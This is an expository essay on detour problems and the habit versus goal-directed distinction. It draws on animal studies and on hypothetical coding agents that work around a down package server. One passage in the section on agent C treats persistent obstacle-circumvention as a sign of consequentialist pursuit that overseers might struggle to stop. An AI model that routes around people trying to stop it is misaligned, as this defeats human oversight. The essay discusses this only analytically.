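# Whether recombining learned routines counts as adaptive replanning

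## Retrying, recombining and searching when a route is blocked

In a detour problem, an obstacle blocks the direct way to a goal but leaves an indirect way open. A dog faces one when there is food on the far side of a fence, and so does a computer program that cannot reach the server it normally downloads from. Psychologists have set such problems for more than a century because an animal's response to a blocked route is a clue to how it picks its actions. The animal may keep pushing at the obstacle, combine things it already knows how to do in an order it has never tried, or work out what the available actions would lead to and take one that reaches the goal. Everyone agrees that the first response is inflexible and the third is flexible, but there is disagreement about whether an agent that gets round an obstacle by recombining old routines has replanned or only appears to have.

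### Dogs, hens and chimpanzees

Kohler's *The Mentality of Apes* (1925) describes the classic cases. Kohler, a psychologist, worked mostly with chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917. In each experiment, he blocked the direct path to some food and left a roundabout one open.

For comparison, he also tested a dog. He led her into a blind alley that ended in a railing, fed her there, and put more food down on the other side. She seemed to hesitate, then turned round and ran out of the alley and around the fence in one smooth curve. At a wire fence, she did the same when he threw the food some distance beyond it. But when he dropped the food just outside the wire, directly in front of her, she stayed where she was and kept pushing at the mesh with her nose, although she had gone around the same fence a little earlier.

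Hens did worse. They rushed at the wire and ran from side to side, even when they knew the fence and most of the way round it. Sometimes this running brought a hen to a place where the detour was short, and some hens then ran straight round while others zigzagged off the wrong way. Later researchers got much better results from chicks only a few days old, so these hens don't show what chickens in general can do. The chimpanzees took ordinary detours so readily, even over scaffolding and up under the roof, that Kohler had to make the problems harder. He once threw a banana out of a high window and closed the shutter. By the time he turned round, a chimpanzee called Sultan was already heading out through the door and down the corridor to the playground.

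Detour tests have since become a standard tool. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 studies on at least 96 species. Consistent with what the dog did at the wire, chickens, dogs, mice and human infants all find a detour harder when they can see the goal clearly through the barrier, and a nearby goal is harder to leave than a distant one. The common explanation is that seeing the goal makes the animal head straight for it, and the animal has to hold that response back before it can do anything else. Many species go round a solid barrier quite well and then bump into a clear one of the same shape, even though they seem to know the way round.

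In *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, Juszczak and Miller (2016) had mice swim round a V-shaped barrier in shallow water to reach a platform. Mice with a clear barrier kept returning to the place right in front of the platform. Psychologists call this perseveration, continuing a response after it has stopped being appropriate. Mice that had practised on a white or striped barrier got round the clear one easily at the first attempt. A failed detour is therefore weak evidence that an animal cannot plan, because the animal may only not have learned yet to stop heading straight for a goal it can see.

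### Routines, and what an agent does with them

Here, a routine is a learned piece of behaviour that can run as a unit, such as pushing a box or running the command that builds a program. An agent's repertoire is all the routines it has learned.

An agent makes a stereotyped retry when it repeats the blocked action or works through a fixed list of fallbacks, whatever the block is. Working through the list counts as stereotyped even though the agent tries different things, because it had the list and its order before the block occurred, and the block doesn't affect either.

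An agent recombines when it puts learned routines together in an order or combination it did not learn. It replans adaptively when, after being blocked, it chooses a new course because of the outcome it expects.

Under these last two definitions, recombination depends on what the new course consists of, and replanning depends on why the agent chose it. A single detour can therefore be both, which causes much of the disagreement.

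One of Kohler's chimpanzees, Chica, recombined learned routines with no sign of replanning. Kohler often showed visitors an experiment in which a chimpanzee swung open a door to reach food hanging high up. After about twenty rounds, the animals began to go to the door even when another method was more obvious. Chica had already mastered reaching high food by jumping from a stick. She now combined the stick with the door, which was new but no better than using the stick alone. Sultan's run to the banana also combined parts he knew well, a door and a corridor, but it took him to where the banana had gone.

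The mice are harder to classify. Juszczak and Miller trained them with the platform touching the barrier, then moved it 56 centimetres away. On the first such trial, 29 of the 34 mice rounded the edge and swam straight for the new position instead of following the barrier to where the platform had been. The researchers concluded that the detour was more than a learned sequence of movements, which seems right. But the mice had learned to swim directly to a visible platform before the researchers put any barrier in the pool. A mouse that rounded the edge and then headed for the platform it saw would take the same path without comparing routes.

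### Four agents and a dead server

The same ambiguity is easier to study in a case where every step is visible. A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that reads and writes files and runs commands to finish a programming task. Suppose it has to make a software library usable by a script that depends on it. Normally one install command fetches the library from a package server, which stores ready-made copies, but the server is down. The outage is an ordinary fault, and nobody has told the agent to avoid the server or the library, so no question of permission arises. The disk holds a folder with the library's source code, left over from an older project.

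Agent A runs the install command again, and then again.

Agent B has memorised a list of fallbacks for a failed install: repeat the command, try a second server, build the library from any source folder on the disk. It runs them in that order, and would do the same if the install had failed because of a misspelt name.

Agent C has no list. While hunting bugs, it learned to search the disk for whatever name an error message contains. While setting up new projects, it learned to build a source folder when one appears on the screen. It has never used these two routines together. Now the install fails with an error message containing the library's name, so C searches the disk for that name. The source folder appears on the screen in the search results, so C builds it.

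Agent D compares routes by whether each would leave the library usable. Waiting for the server might take all day. An old copy in the machine's download cache would install in a second, but it lacks a function the script calls. Building from the source folder would take a few minutes and give a working copy, so D does that.

B, C and D all succeed, and the logs of the commands they ran are much alike. The logs of C and D could match line for line: a failed install, a search of the disk, a build and a passing test. B's log also has a second failed install and a failed attempt at the other server before the build. D might easily have tried the other server too, because it would have been the quickest route if it had worked.

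A can still succeed if the fault clears after a minute, and it would then finish before the agents that started a build. Repeating what worked before can also be faster for animals. Shajid Pyari, Vékony and colleagues (2022), in *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs*, tested 53 cats and 38 small dogs on the same V-shaped fence. The dogs tended to repeat whichever side had worked before, while the cats chose a side regardless of which had worked, and the dogs got to the food sooner. Success depends on the state of the server, or the shape of the fence, as much as on how the agent chose.

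C and D differ in what they would have done if the source folder had held the same outdated version as the cache. D would have skipped that version, while C would have built it because the folder would have looked the same on the screen. Psychologists test for habit in a similar way, by changing what an action is worth and checking whether the action changes.

### Can an observer tell them apart by watching?

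Kohler had this problem with his hens, because a hen that blunders to the end of a fence covers about the same ground as a dog that sees the way round. He thought an observer could tell them apart by the form of the movement. A real solution is one unbroken run, often with a sudden start, while a lucky one is a series of separate movements that stop and begin again. This rule probably works for hens, but it seems to be backwards for software. B never hesitates, because it has nothing to consider, while D stops to check. The rule has trouble with chimpanzees too, since Kohler noted that their solutions became faster with repetition but, if anything, less intelligent.

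He argued mainly against the theory that an animal first solves a problem through a string of chance movements, which success then makes repeatable. His case was strong, because his chimpanzees made very few chance movements when they were after food. They tried one sensible thing, stopped, looked around, and tried another. But his case does not apply to agent C, whose moves are neither random nor taken from a finished sequence.

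He did consider something closer to C, that small actions might develop separately and join up later. He answered that a part such as getting the end of a stick behind a banana brings the animal no food, so on the chance theory nothing would preserve it. This objection holds only if the part has never brought a reward by itself. Both of C's routines have done so in other jobs, as had the separate skills of pushing a box and climbing one that psychologists later trained in pigeons.

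Success at a detour does not show that the solver keeps the goal in mind. In one test, young chicks saw a goal behind a barrier, then had to turn away from it and enter one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Roboticists copied the set-up with robots that had no map and no stored position for the goal, and 22 of 24 robots chose correctly, about as well as the chicks did. Kabadayi and colleagues conclude that the robots' success does not establish how chicks solve the problem, only that an inner representation of the goal is not strictly necessary. Sovrano, Baratti and Potrich (2018), in *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes*, tested 149 fish in a similar box, and 104 made a correct first choice. They lean towards thinking that the fish remember a goal they can no longer see, but accept that simple exploration could also explain the result.

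### Where agent C belongs

The remaining questions are whether C belongs with the agents that react to a block or with the agent that selects a course of action for its result, and whether the answer matters for claims about what agents pursue.

The distinction between replanning and recombining learned routines could matter quite a lot. Consequentialist pursuit means selecting actions because they are expected to bring about an outcome, whatever means that takes. An agent that keeps finding ways round obstacles looks like a good example, and some people who worry about advanced AI treat this persistence as a warning sign. If the detours work the way C's do, the sign is less reliable, since C gets round only the obstacles its repertoire happens to cover. But a repertoire might cover nearly every obstacle the agent meets, and then the distinction would do little to reassure anyone trying to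 stop it.

Researchers have taken four main views of cases like this. Many students of animal learning divide actions into habits, which a situation triggers regardless of what the result is now worth, and goal-directed actions, which depend on knowing and wanting the result. They would ask which kind of action C's build command is. Others, in the behaviourist tradition, hold that separately learned routines can join up under the control of the situation and solve a new problem without planning, so C is the right model for many detours that look planned. A third view, from planning theory, is that planners also assemble ready-made pieces, so recombination is part of planning and C differs from D only in how it chooses the combination. Some researchers on human decision-making think C can't be classed as one or the other, because there is a continuous range of mixtures between choice by stored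 habit and choice by computed consequences.

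## The view that habits and goal-directed actions are two kinds

Psychologists who divide actions into habits and goal-directed actions would examine agent C's detour one action at a time. They have had a way to tell the two kinds apart in rats pressing levers since the early 1980s.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who did much of this work, call an animal's action goal-directed if the animal takes it because it knows the action causes a particular result (the belief criterion) and because it wants that result now (the desire criterion). A learned action that fails either criterion is a habit. Habits are often useful, and most formed because they worked. But the situation triggers them, so they continue after the action stops producing the result or the animal stops wanting it.

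The criteria come from an older dispute, which Drummond and Niv (2020) retell in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Edward Thorndike thought that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, but is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn which actions lead to which outcomes. Both accounts predict that a trained rat will keep pressing a lever for food as long as nothing changes. To test between them, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the pressing changes too.

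### Spoiling the reward

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. They also gave the rats a second kind, which arrived regardless of what the rats did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then made the rats averse to one of the foods by making them ill after they ate it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group.

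All the rats had pressed the same lever, eaten both the food it earned and another food, and fallen ill. When the lever was returned but no longer delivered food, the rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others. If they had learned only a link between the lever and pressing, they would have had no reason to press less, because they had not touched the lever while learning to dislike the food. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation.

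The test must withhold food, because rats that receive food they no longer like could learn during the test to press less for it. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to their sucrose pellets pressed as much as rats without one when no pellets came, but less when pellets did come. Someone who had run only the rewarded test would have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

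The usual explanation for such habits is long practice. In the experiments that Drummond and Niv describe, rats with about 4 daily training sessions press much less after devaluation, while rats with 15 sessions keep pressing. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because the rat stops experiencing any connection between how much it presses and how much it eats, not because of the number of sessions itself. Once a rat presses fast and steadily, it no longer sees what happens when it presses less. As evidence, he pointed out that even limited training favours habits if pressing more brings hardly any extra food. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training. If he is right, nobody can tell from the command alone which kind C's build command is.

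A goal-directed animal can fail the test for the desire criterion because it doesn't yet know that it no longer wants the result. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press for pellets while hungry and were tested when they were no longer hungry. They pressed as much as hungry rats did, unless they had eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry at some point between training and test. Apparently a rat has to find out that pellets are less good when it isn't hungry before that can affect what it does.

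### Breaking the link between press and pellet

Devaluation leaves the lever's effect alone and changes what the effect is worth. Contingency degradation does the reverse. The food stays as good as it was, but pressing stops making a difference to whether it comes. Psychologists measure that difference as

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \text{not } A)$$

where $P(O \mid A)$ is the probability of the outcome $O$ when the animal takes the action $A$, and $P(O \mid \text{not } A)$ is its probability when the animal doesn't. Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in twenty and nothing else brings one, so that $\Delta P$ is 0.05. The experimenter then starts dropping free pellets, with the same chance of one in twenty for every second in which the rat doesn't press. $\Delta P$ is now zero, and the rat would do as well by sitting still. But presses still pay off as often as before, so on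 Thorndike's account the reward should go on strengthening the link.

Balleine and Dickinson (1998), in *Goal-directed instrumental action*, trained rats to perform two actions that earned different foods, then began giving them one of the foods for free. The rats cut back on the action that earned that food. This selective drop is better evidence than a general slowdown would have been, since free food might slow rats down just by filling them up or keeping them busy.

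If habits are a distinct kind, an action that fails one test for goal-directed action should tend to fail the other. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports a case where this happened. Free rewards did not change how fast the rats pressed the lever. A few days later, the experimenters made the rats averse to the reward. The rats then ate much less of it, even in the box with the lever, but they pressed as much as before.

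Failing a devaluation test is weaker evidence than passing one, though. A rat that presses the lever less after devaluation must have connected the lever with the food, but a rat that keeps pressing as before may have a habit, or it may have missed the change or failed to connect it with the lever.

Lesion studies avoid part of this problem. Drummond and Niv describe rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, that stayed sensitive to devaluation after the long training that normally produces habits. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, were insensitive even after moderate training. A single mechanism that grew more rigid with practice might explain one of these effects, but it is hard to see how it would explain both, so the lesions are probably the best evidence that rats have two kinds of control rather than one that varies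 in strength.

### A stored number and a search

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, described the split mathematically. They used reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. In this theory, an action's value is the reward the agent can expect it to bring, including reward that arrives several steps later. Daw and colleagues proposed that the goal-directed system calculates this value when it has to choose, while the habit system looks up a value it stored earlier. The first method is called model-based control, because it needs a model of what leads to what, and the second is called model-free control.

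The model-based value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the animal's situation, $a$ is an action it could take there, and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability that it eventually gets the reward if it takes $a$ and then chooses as well as possible. Each $s'$ is a situation that might come next, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to it. $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the value of the best action $a'$ in $s'$, and $\sum_{s'}$ means adding up over every possible $s'$. The calculation stops at situations where the task ends, and there $Q$ is $R(s)$, the probability of finding the reward. Daw and colleagues also use $R(s)$ to represent how much the reward is worth.

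A rat that presses the lever hears food drop into a tray, goes to the tray and eats. Eating is worth 1, so going to the tray is worth 1, so pressing is worth 1. Once the food is spoiled, $R$ for eating falls to 0. The next time the rat calculates the value of pressing from this chain, it gets 0, although it hasn't pressed the lever since the food was spoiled.

There are several model-free methods. A standard one is Q-learning, which Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, sets out. After each action the agent adjusts one stored number:

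$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \left[ r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t) \right]$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps, so $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward that followed, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that resulted. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, or how much better or worse things turned out than the agent predicted from the stored value. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves the stored value towards what happened.

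Neither $T$ nor $R$ appears in this rule. The agent needs no record of where an action leads or what reward follows, and it adjusts an action's value only after taking the action. Drummond and Niv use the example of hearing about a road block. A stored value is a single total of all the reward expected from then on, so a driver who relies on it can't adjust only the part that the road block affects. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) point out in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that a driver with a model can change the blocked stretch alone. Every route that uses the stretch then gets a new value. The successor representation lies between the two methods, because it stores predictions of which states will follow and combines them with current rewards.

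Daw and colleagues also explained why a brain would have both systems. Looking up a value takes almost no effort, but the values need a lot of experience to become accurate. A search makes better use of limited experience, though its errors build up with each step ahead. They suggested that the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain. That would explain why control passes to habit with practice. It would also explain why rats that can take two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, since they have less experience with each action. Actions just before the food seem to stay sensitive too, since the search from there is short, but Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence is less persuasive.

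### The blocked maze

In *"Insight" in Rats* (1930), Tolman and Honzik tested rats on a detour problem. Their maze had a short, a medium and a long path from a starting area to food. The short and medium paths joined into one shared stretch just before the food, and the long path bypassed it. The rats learned to prefer the shortest open path. When a barrier blocked the short path before the shared stretch, they took the medium one.

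Tolman and Honzik then put the barrier in the stretch shared by the short and medium paths. A rat ran down the short path, met the barrier and came back to the start. The medium path had been the right choice at every earlier barrier, but this one blocked it too. Most of the rats skipped the medium path and took the long one.

A rat choosing by stored values could not have done this. Suppose the short, medium and long paths have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.1. If a blocked run brings no food and no expectation of later food, the update rule lowers only the value of the path just tried, by a tenth. A rat that always took the path with the highest value would run into the barrier seven times, four on the short path and three on the medium one, before trying the long path. With a learning rate of 1, a single failure would reduce a path's value to zero, but the rat would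 still have to try the medium path once.

With the model-based equation, one collision is enough to make both paths through the shared stretch worthless, because the rat sets $T$ for getting through that stretch to zero.

Even if the rats simply came to dislike the place where they had met the barrier, a rat back at the start could avoid the medium path for that reason only if it knew that the path leads there, and this is knowledge of what leads to what. An agent could also revise its stored values between runs by replaying remembered steps, a method Jensen describes under the name DYNA. It would then need a record of which step follows which, and that record would serve as a model.

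None of this requires the rat to reflect on its options as a human would. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated rat whose network of artificial neurons learns the same kind of task. As the simulated rat explores, the network strengthens connections between neighbouring places. When the rat has to choose, a signal spreads backwards from the goal through these connections and weakens at every relay, so it arrives strongest along the shortest connected route, and the rat sets off that way. Martinet and colleagues note that an animal that stored each route separately, as its own string of places and moves, might not solve detours at all. It has to merge the routes into one map, because otherwise nothing in its memory represents that two routes share a stretch.

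The experiment also distinguishes replanning from following a list of fallbacks. A rat that had learned "if the short path fails, take the medium one" would have done well throughout training and then run into the barrier. Agent B works from such a list. To detect this, the experimenter has to do the same thing and move the block to a place where the next item on the list fails for the same reason as the last one.

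### Repeating and switching in language-model agents

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, apply the split to agents built on language models. They think evaluators learn too little from whether an agent finishes its task, and they propose five further scores. One measures adaptive interaction, the capacity to revise strategy in response to feedback within a session, which they equate with model-based control. On this test, an agent counts as model-free if it repeats the same call after an error, and as model-based if it detects the type of error and switches strategy.

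To measure this, they would plant different types of errors in the output of the agent's tools during an ordinary task, then check whether the response varies with the type of error and whether the agent revises its plan. They suggest scoring the rate at which the agent follows a failed approach with a different one. So far they have a design but no results, and they call their measures illustrative.

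In the package-server example, agent A never switches, so its rate is zero. B repeats the install command once, then tries a second server, then builds from source, so it switches twice after three failures. C and D each fail once and then do something else, so both get a perfect rate. The score would therefore distinguish A from the other three agents, but not C from D.

Checking whether the response varies with the error would catch B, which runs through the same list even when the cause is a misspelt name. But someone could easily give B a separate list for each type of error, and it would then detect the type and switch strategy without working out what any of its commands leads to. A model-free agent can also respond differently to different errors, because it stores a value for each action in each situation and the error message is part of the situation. Drummond and Niv make the same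 point about people. Someone walking home out of habit still turns left at the correct corner.

Repetition is just as ambiguous. A model-free agent eventually stops repeating a failing call, because each failure lowers the call's value until another action has a higher value, as happened with the paths in the maze. D would repeat the install command if it had read that the server would be back in thirty seconds, since waiting and retrying would then be the quickest way to get a usable library. D would get a low score for that, even though it chose to retry because of the expected result.

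Upreti and colleagues say that their scores describe behaviour and leave open whether the agent understands anything. Their criterion seems useful for finding agents that get stuck, but it fails as a test for model-based control because it changes only the error, and any agent that has learned how to handle errors can respond to that change.

Tests modelled on the ones for rats would change whether the result is wanted, or how much the action affects it. Suppose that, just as the install fails, the user writes that the script no longer needs the library. C still has an error message with a name in it, so it searches the disk, finds the folder and builds, while D stops. Or suppose the agent has read that the computer restores missing libraries by itself within a minute. $\Delta P$ for building is then close to zero, so D waits while C builds. Both tests require the agent to take in the new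 information, so an agent that builds anyway may have a habit or may have overlooked the message.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

If practice turns actions into habits, it should do so in people as well as rats, and for a while it seemed to. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, had people press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but people with three days of training did not.

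Others have struggled to get this result. In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments that tried and failed to produce habits by extended training. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) ran a study in four laboratories, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. Longer training had no statistically detectable effect on whether people's behaviour was habitual. In an unplanned analysis, people low in one component of stress showed the expected shift from goal-directed to habitual behaviour, while people high in it seemed habitual from the start. That effect might be real, but it is weak evidence until a planned study replicates it.

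Defenders of the split reply that these experiments use the wrong kind of task. People in them usually make different responses for different snacks, and rats trained that way also stay goal-directed, even after long training. Defenders also argue that people in a laboratory have time to think and can override a habit before it shows.

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tested the second reply. They had people practise pressing a key for each of several symbols and then swapped some of the pairings. Given time, people pressed the new keys. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, those with several days of practice often pressed the old key, while those with little practice did not. This is positive evidence of a stored response, which a failed devaluation test can't provide. But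 the experiment changed which key was correct, so it doesn't show people pursuing a result they no longer want.

Kool and colleagues describe related evidence from a game with two choices. The first usually leads to one of two places, but occasionally to the other, and the second, made there, may win money. Players who use a model of the game take those odds into account, while players who rely on stored values tend to repeat any first choice that ended in a reward. When players also had to hold two numbers in mind, their choices showed almost no sign of model-based control. Here, too, people made the simpler kind of choice as soon as they were busy, without long practice.

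These replies make it reasonable to believe that people have both kinds of control. They also weaken the claim that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits, at least over a few days in a laboratory. That claim was the most useful part of the theory for predicting which of a person's actions would be habits. The distinction can still hold without it, because the two criteria define the kinds regardless of what produces them.

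### When a recombined route counts

The two criteria do not refer to what a course of action is made of or whether the agent has run it before. On this view, then, the novelty of a combination does not determine whether it is goal-directed. A new combination can be two habits in a row, with the first happening to produce the situation that triggers the second, while a familiar route can be goal-directed if the agent still takes it because of where it leads.

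They would also allow a single detour to be partly habitual and partly goal-directed. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food, and tested them after they had eaten their fill. The rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less, so only the second action in the learned sequence depended on wanting the food. An agent might also choose a whole learned sequence for its outcome and then run through it without checking, in which case only the choice would meet the criteria.

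Kohler's chimpanzee Sultan, who ran out of the door and down the corridor after a banana, would very likely have passed this test, but Kohler never checked whether Sultan would still go after a spoiled banana. A program is easier to test because the experimenter can restart it from the moment of the block and change one fact each time. C's detour is new and works, but C still builds the library when the user no longer needs it, and when building it no longer makes any difference. On this view, C has therefore not replanned and belongs with A and B.

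## The view that recombination solves detours without planning

Behaviourists would agree that agent C did not plan its detour. They would add that animals, and perhaps people, may use the same process to solve many problems that seem to need a plan. Behaviourists explain an animal's behaviour by its history of rewards and its current surroundings, without referring to its thoughts. The best-known evidence that such explanations can account for new solutions as well as old habits comes from pigeons that the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleagues trained at Harvard in the early 1980s.

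### Pigeons with a box and a banana

Kohler hung a banana out of his chimpanzees' reach and left a wooden crate a few metres away. After jumping for the banana many times without success, one chimpanzee paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate, sprang up from it and tore the banana down. Kohler took sudden, smooth solutions like this as signs of insight. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, guessed that the chimpanzee had already learned to push things towards targets and to climb on things to reach others. Pigeons normally do neither, so the researchers could teach each skill separately and see which ones mattered.

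They used eleven pigeons, a cardboard box 8 centimetres high and a small model banana. The full training had three parts. In the first, a bird earned grain by pushing the box towards a green spot, which the trainers kept moving along the foot of the wall. Pushing earned nothing when there was no spot, and the birds learned not to push without one. The birds never saw the banana during this part. In the second, the trainers fixed the box to the floor under the banana, and the bird earned grain by climbing up and pecking the banana. In the third, the trainers left the bird alone with the banana hanging out of reach until the bird stopped jumping or flying at it.

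In the test, the researchers hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. Three birds with the full training behaved almost identically. Each stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, it began to push the box towards the banana, glancing up and correcting its course as it went. It stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. None of the three had met the problem before, and they solved it in 49, 67 and 101 seconds. A fourth bird with the same training took 24 minutes, but the researchers had added 1,000 watts of lighting for filming. Once they turned the lights down, it solved the problem in under four minutes.

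The other seven birds each missed part of the training. Two had learned to peck the banana but not to climb, and they stretched for a few minutes and gave up. Two had learned to climb and peck but not to push, and they never pushed the box. Two had learned to push, but not towards anything. They pushed the box all over the floor, and one stopped in the right place after more than 14 minutes. The last bird had both skills, but nobody had taught it to stop jumping and flying at the banana. It kept doing this for several minutes, like Kohler's chimpanzees, and solved the problem after about seven.

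The groups had only one or two birds each, but the differences between them were large. A pigeon apparently needs both routines and needs to have learned pushing as a way to get the box to a particular place.

### How the old routines join up

Epstein and colleagues explained the solution without supposing that the pigeons foresaw any of it. Their explanation, with some later additions, relies on extinction, resurgence and automatic chaining. Extinction is the fading of a learned behaviour that has stopped earning a reward. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, Epstein (1985) defines resurgence as the tendency for behaviours that were rewarded earlier in similar situations to return when a recently rewarded behaviour stops earning a reward. Automatic chaining happens when an animal's own action changes what it sees, and the new sight triggers another learned action.

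At the start of the test, the bird sees a banana, which it has learned to peck, and a box, which it has learned to push. The two behaviours compete, and the bird looks confused. Stretching for the banana earns nothing, and the bird has recently learned that jumping at it doesn't either, so both soon fade. Behaviour towards the box is now relatively stronger, and the bird turns to face it. It then sees roughly what it saw when pushing earned grain, so it pushes. As the box gets closer to the banana, the scene looks more like the one in which climbing and pecking were rewarded. When the two are similar enough, the bird stops pushing, climbs onto the box and pecks the banana.

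Agent C's detour works the same way. Its search puts the source folder on the screen, and the folder's appearance triggers the build.

Epstein and colleagues admitted that this explanation covers why the birds pushed the box, but not why they pushed it towards the banana, which doesn't look like a green spot. In a small pilot study, two birds that had learned to push towards the spot, but never to peck the banana, did not push the box towards the banana. After the trainers rewarded them for pecking the banana, both did. Epstein concluded that the birds treated the spot and the banana alike because both had led to food, which he calls functional generalisation.

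This is more a name for what happened than an explanation of it. A bird that pushes a box towards something because it has led to food is already doing something a little like pursuing a goal. Still, both birds in the pilot study pushed the box to the banana and stopped without climbing it, so they probably didn't push it there to stand on it.

### Adding a third and a fourth routine

During their climbing lessons, the birds in the first experiment had seen the box under the banana. According to the explanation above, seeing it there makes them stop pushing. Epstein therefore trained another pigeon that had never seen this arrangement. In separate exercises over 11 weeks, the bird learned to climb the box with nothing above it, to peck the banana when it was within reach, and to push the box towards the spot.

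The bird solved the problem in about a minute, but clumsily. The box reached the banana after 34 seconds, and the bird kept pecking the box weakly back and forth for some time. Then it climbed up facing the wrong way, made a preening movement, stumbled and flapped its wings. It pecked the banana only when it turned to the right. According to Epstein, pushing faded while the box was still near the banana, climbing came back by resurgence, and the bird pecked because turning had brought the banana into view. He insisted that the bird had not climbed in order to peck.

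The clumsy solution is in some ways better evidence for Epstein's view than the smooth ones. A pigeon that knew what the box was for would hardly need to turn the right way by chance after climbing onto it. Removing one sight from the training also disrupted the part of the performance that, on his explanation, depends on it. But Epstein was explaining one bird's behavior after watching the video. By his own reasoning, the bird should also have been inclined to climb the box at the start. It did not, and he said only that he would expect to see early climbing in repeats of the experiment.

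In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) added a clear door, with the box in an enclosure behind it. The bird had separately learned to open the door, push, climb and peck. It began opening the door after about ten seconds and kept pecking at it once it was open. After 107 seconds it started to push the box out, but it stopped halfway across the chamber, climbed onto the box and stretched for the banana. It got down, pecked at the door again, and climbed the box once more before pushing it the rest of the way. It pecked the banana after 237 seconds. Epstein tested only one bird, and he warned that having the right routines does not guarantee success. For example, the box could easily have got stuck behind the open door.

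### A box that no pigeon can stand on

The pigeons may still have understood why the box helped. To test this directly, Robert Cook and Catherine Fowler of Tufts University first repeated the original experiment. Their first bird, 2B, learned to push a box to a black dot and to stand on a fixed box and peck a banana. In the test, it pushed the box around for 20 minutes, covering nearly the whole floor. The box was often near the banana, but the bird kept pushing.

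Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, traced 2B's failure to its training. They had always given the bird food the moment the box reached the dot, so it may have learned to push until food came. Epstein and colleagues had also made sure that pushing without a spot earned nothing, a step Cook and Fowler had left out. They then added two five-minute periods with no dot and no reward to each session, and a two-second delay between the box reaching the dot and the food. After six such sessions, 2B no longer pushed when the dot was absent, and when it was present, the bird pushed the box onto it and waited. It then solved the banana problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. Cook and Fowler made the same changes to the training of a second bird, 1A, before its first test, and it solved the problem on its first attempt, in 166 seconds.

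Both birds also succeeded with a red box that they had stood on but never pushed, although they took 470 and 586 seconds. That could mean they had an idea of what boxes are good for, or equally that a habit of pushing one box had spread to another of the same shape.

To find out, Cook and Fowler made two blue boxes of the same size, one with a flat top and the other with a funnel sticking up in the middle and blunt metal prongs around the edge, like the devices that keep pigeons off buildings. They rewarded 1A and a new bird, 3L, for pushing each box to the dot, and the birds learned to move both. Then they put the two boxes in the arena at the same distance from the banana.

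The table shows how far each bird moved each box and, in brackets, the share of its movements that brought the box closer to the banana. The single-box tests are for comparison.

| Bird and test | Useful box | Useless box | Time to reach the banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, one box | 136 cm (86%) | absent | 166 s |
| 1A, two boxes, first test | 108 cm (53%) | 138 cm (73%) | did not reach it |
| 1A, two boxes, second test | 335 cm (48%) | 237 cm (69%) | did not reach it |
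| 3L, two boxes, first test | 597 cm (53%) | moved aside early | 214 s |
| 3L, two boxes, second test | 183 cm (75%) | 302 cm (55%) | 262 s |
| 3L, one box | 45 cm (92%) | absent | 24 s |
| 3L, two boxes, third test | 103 cm (55%) | 64 cm (69%) | 57 s |

Bird 1A showed no preference for the useful box. Bird 3L mostly moved the useful box in its first test, mostly the useless one in its second, and both in its third. It could certainly see the difference between them, because when Cook and Fowler later rewarded it only for moving the useless box, it learned to move only that one by the end of the first session. A third pigeon also failed with two boxes, but it hardly touched either, and nobody checked whether it could solve the problem with one.

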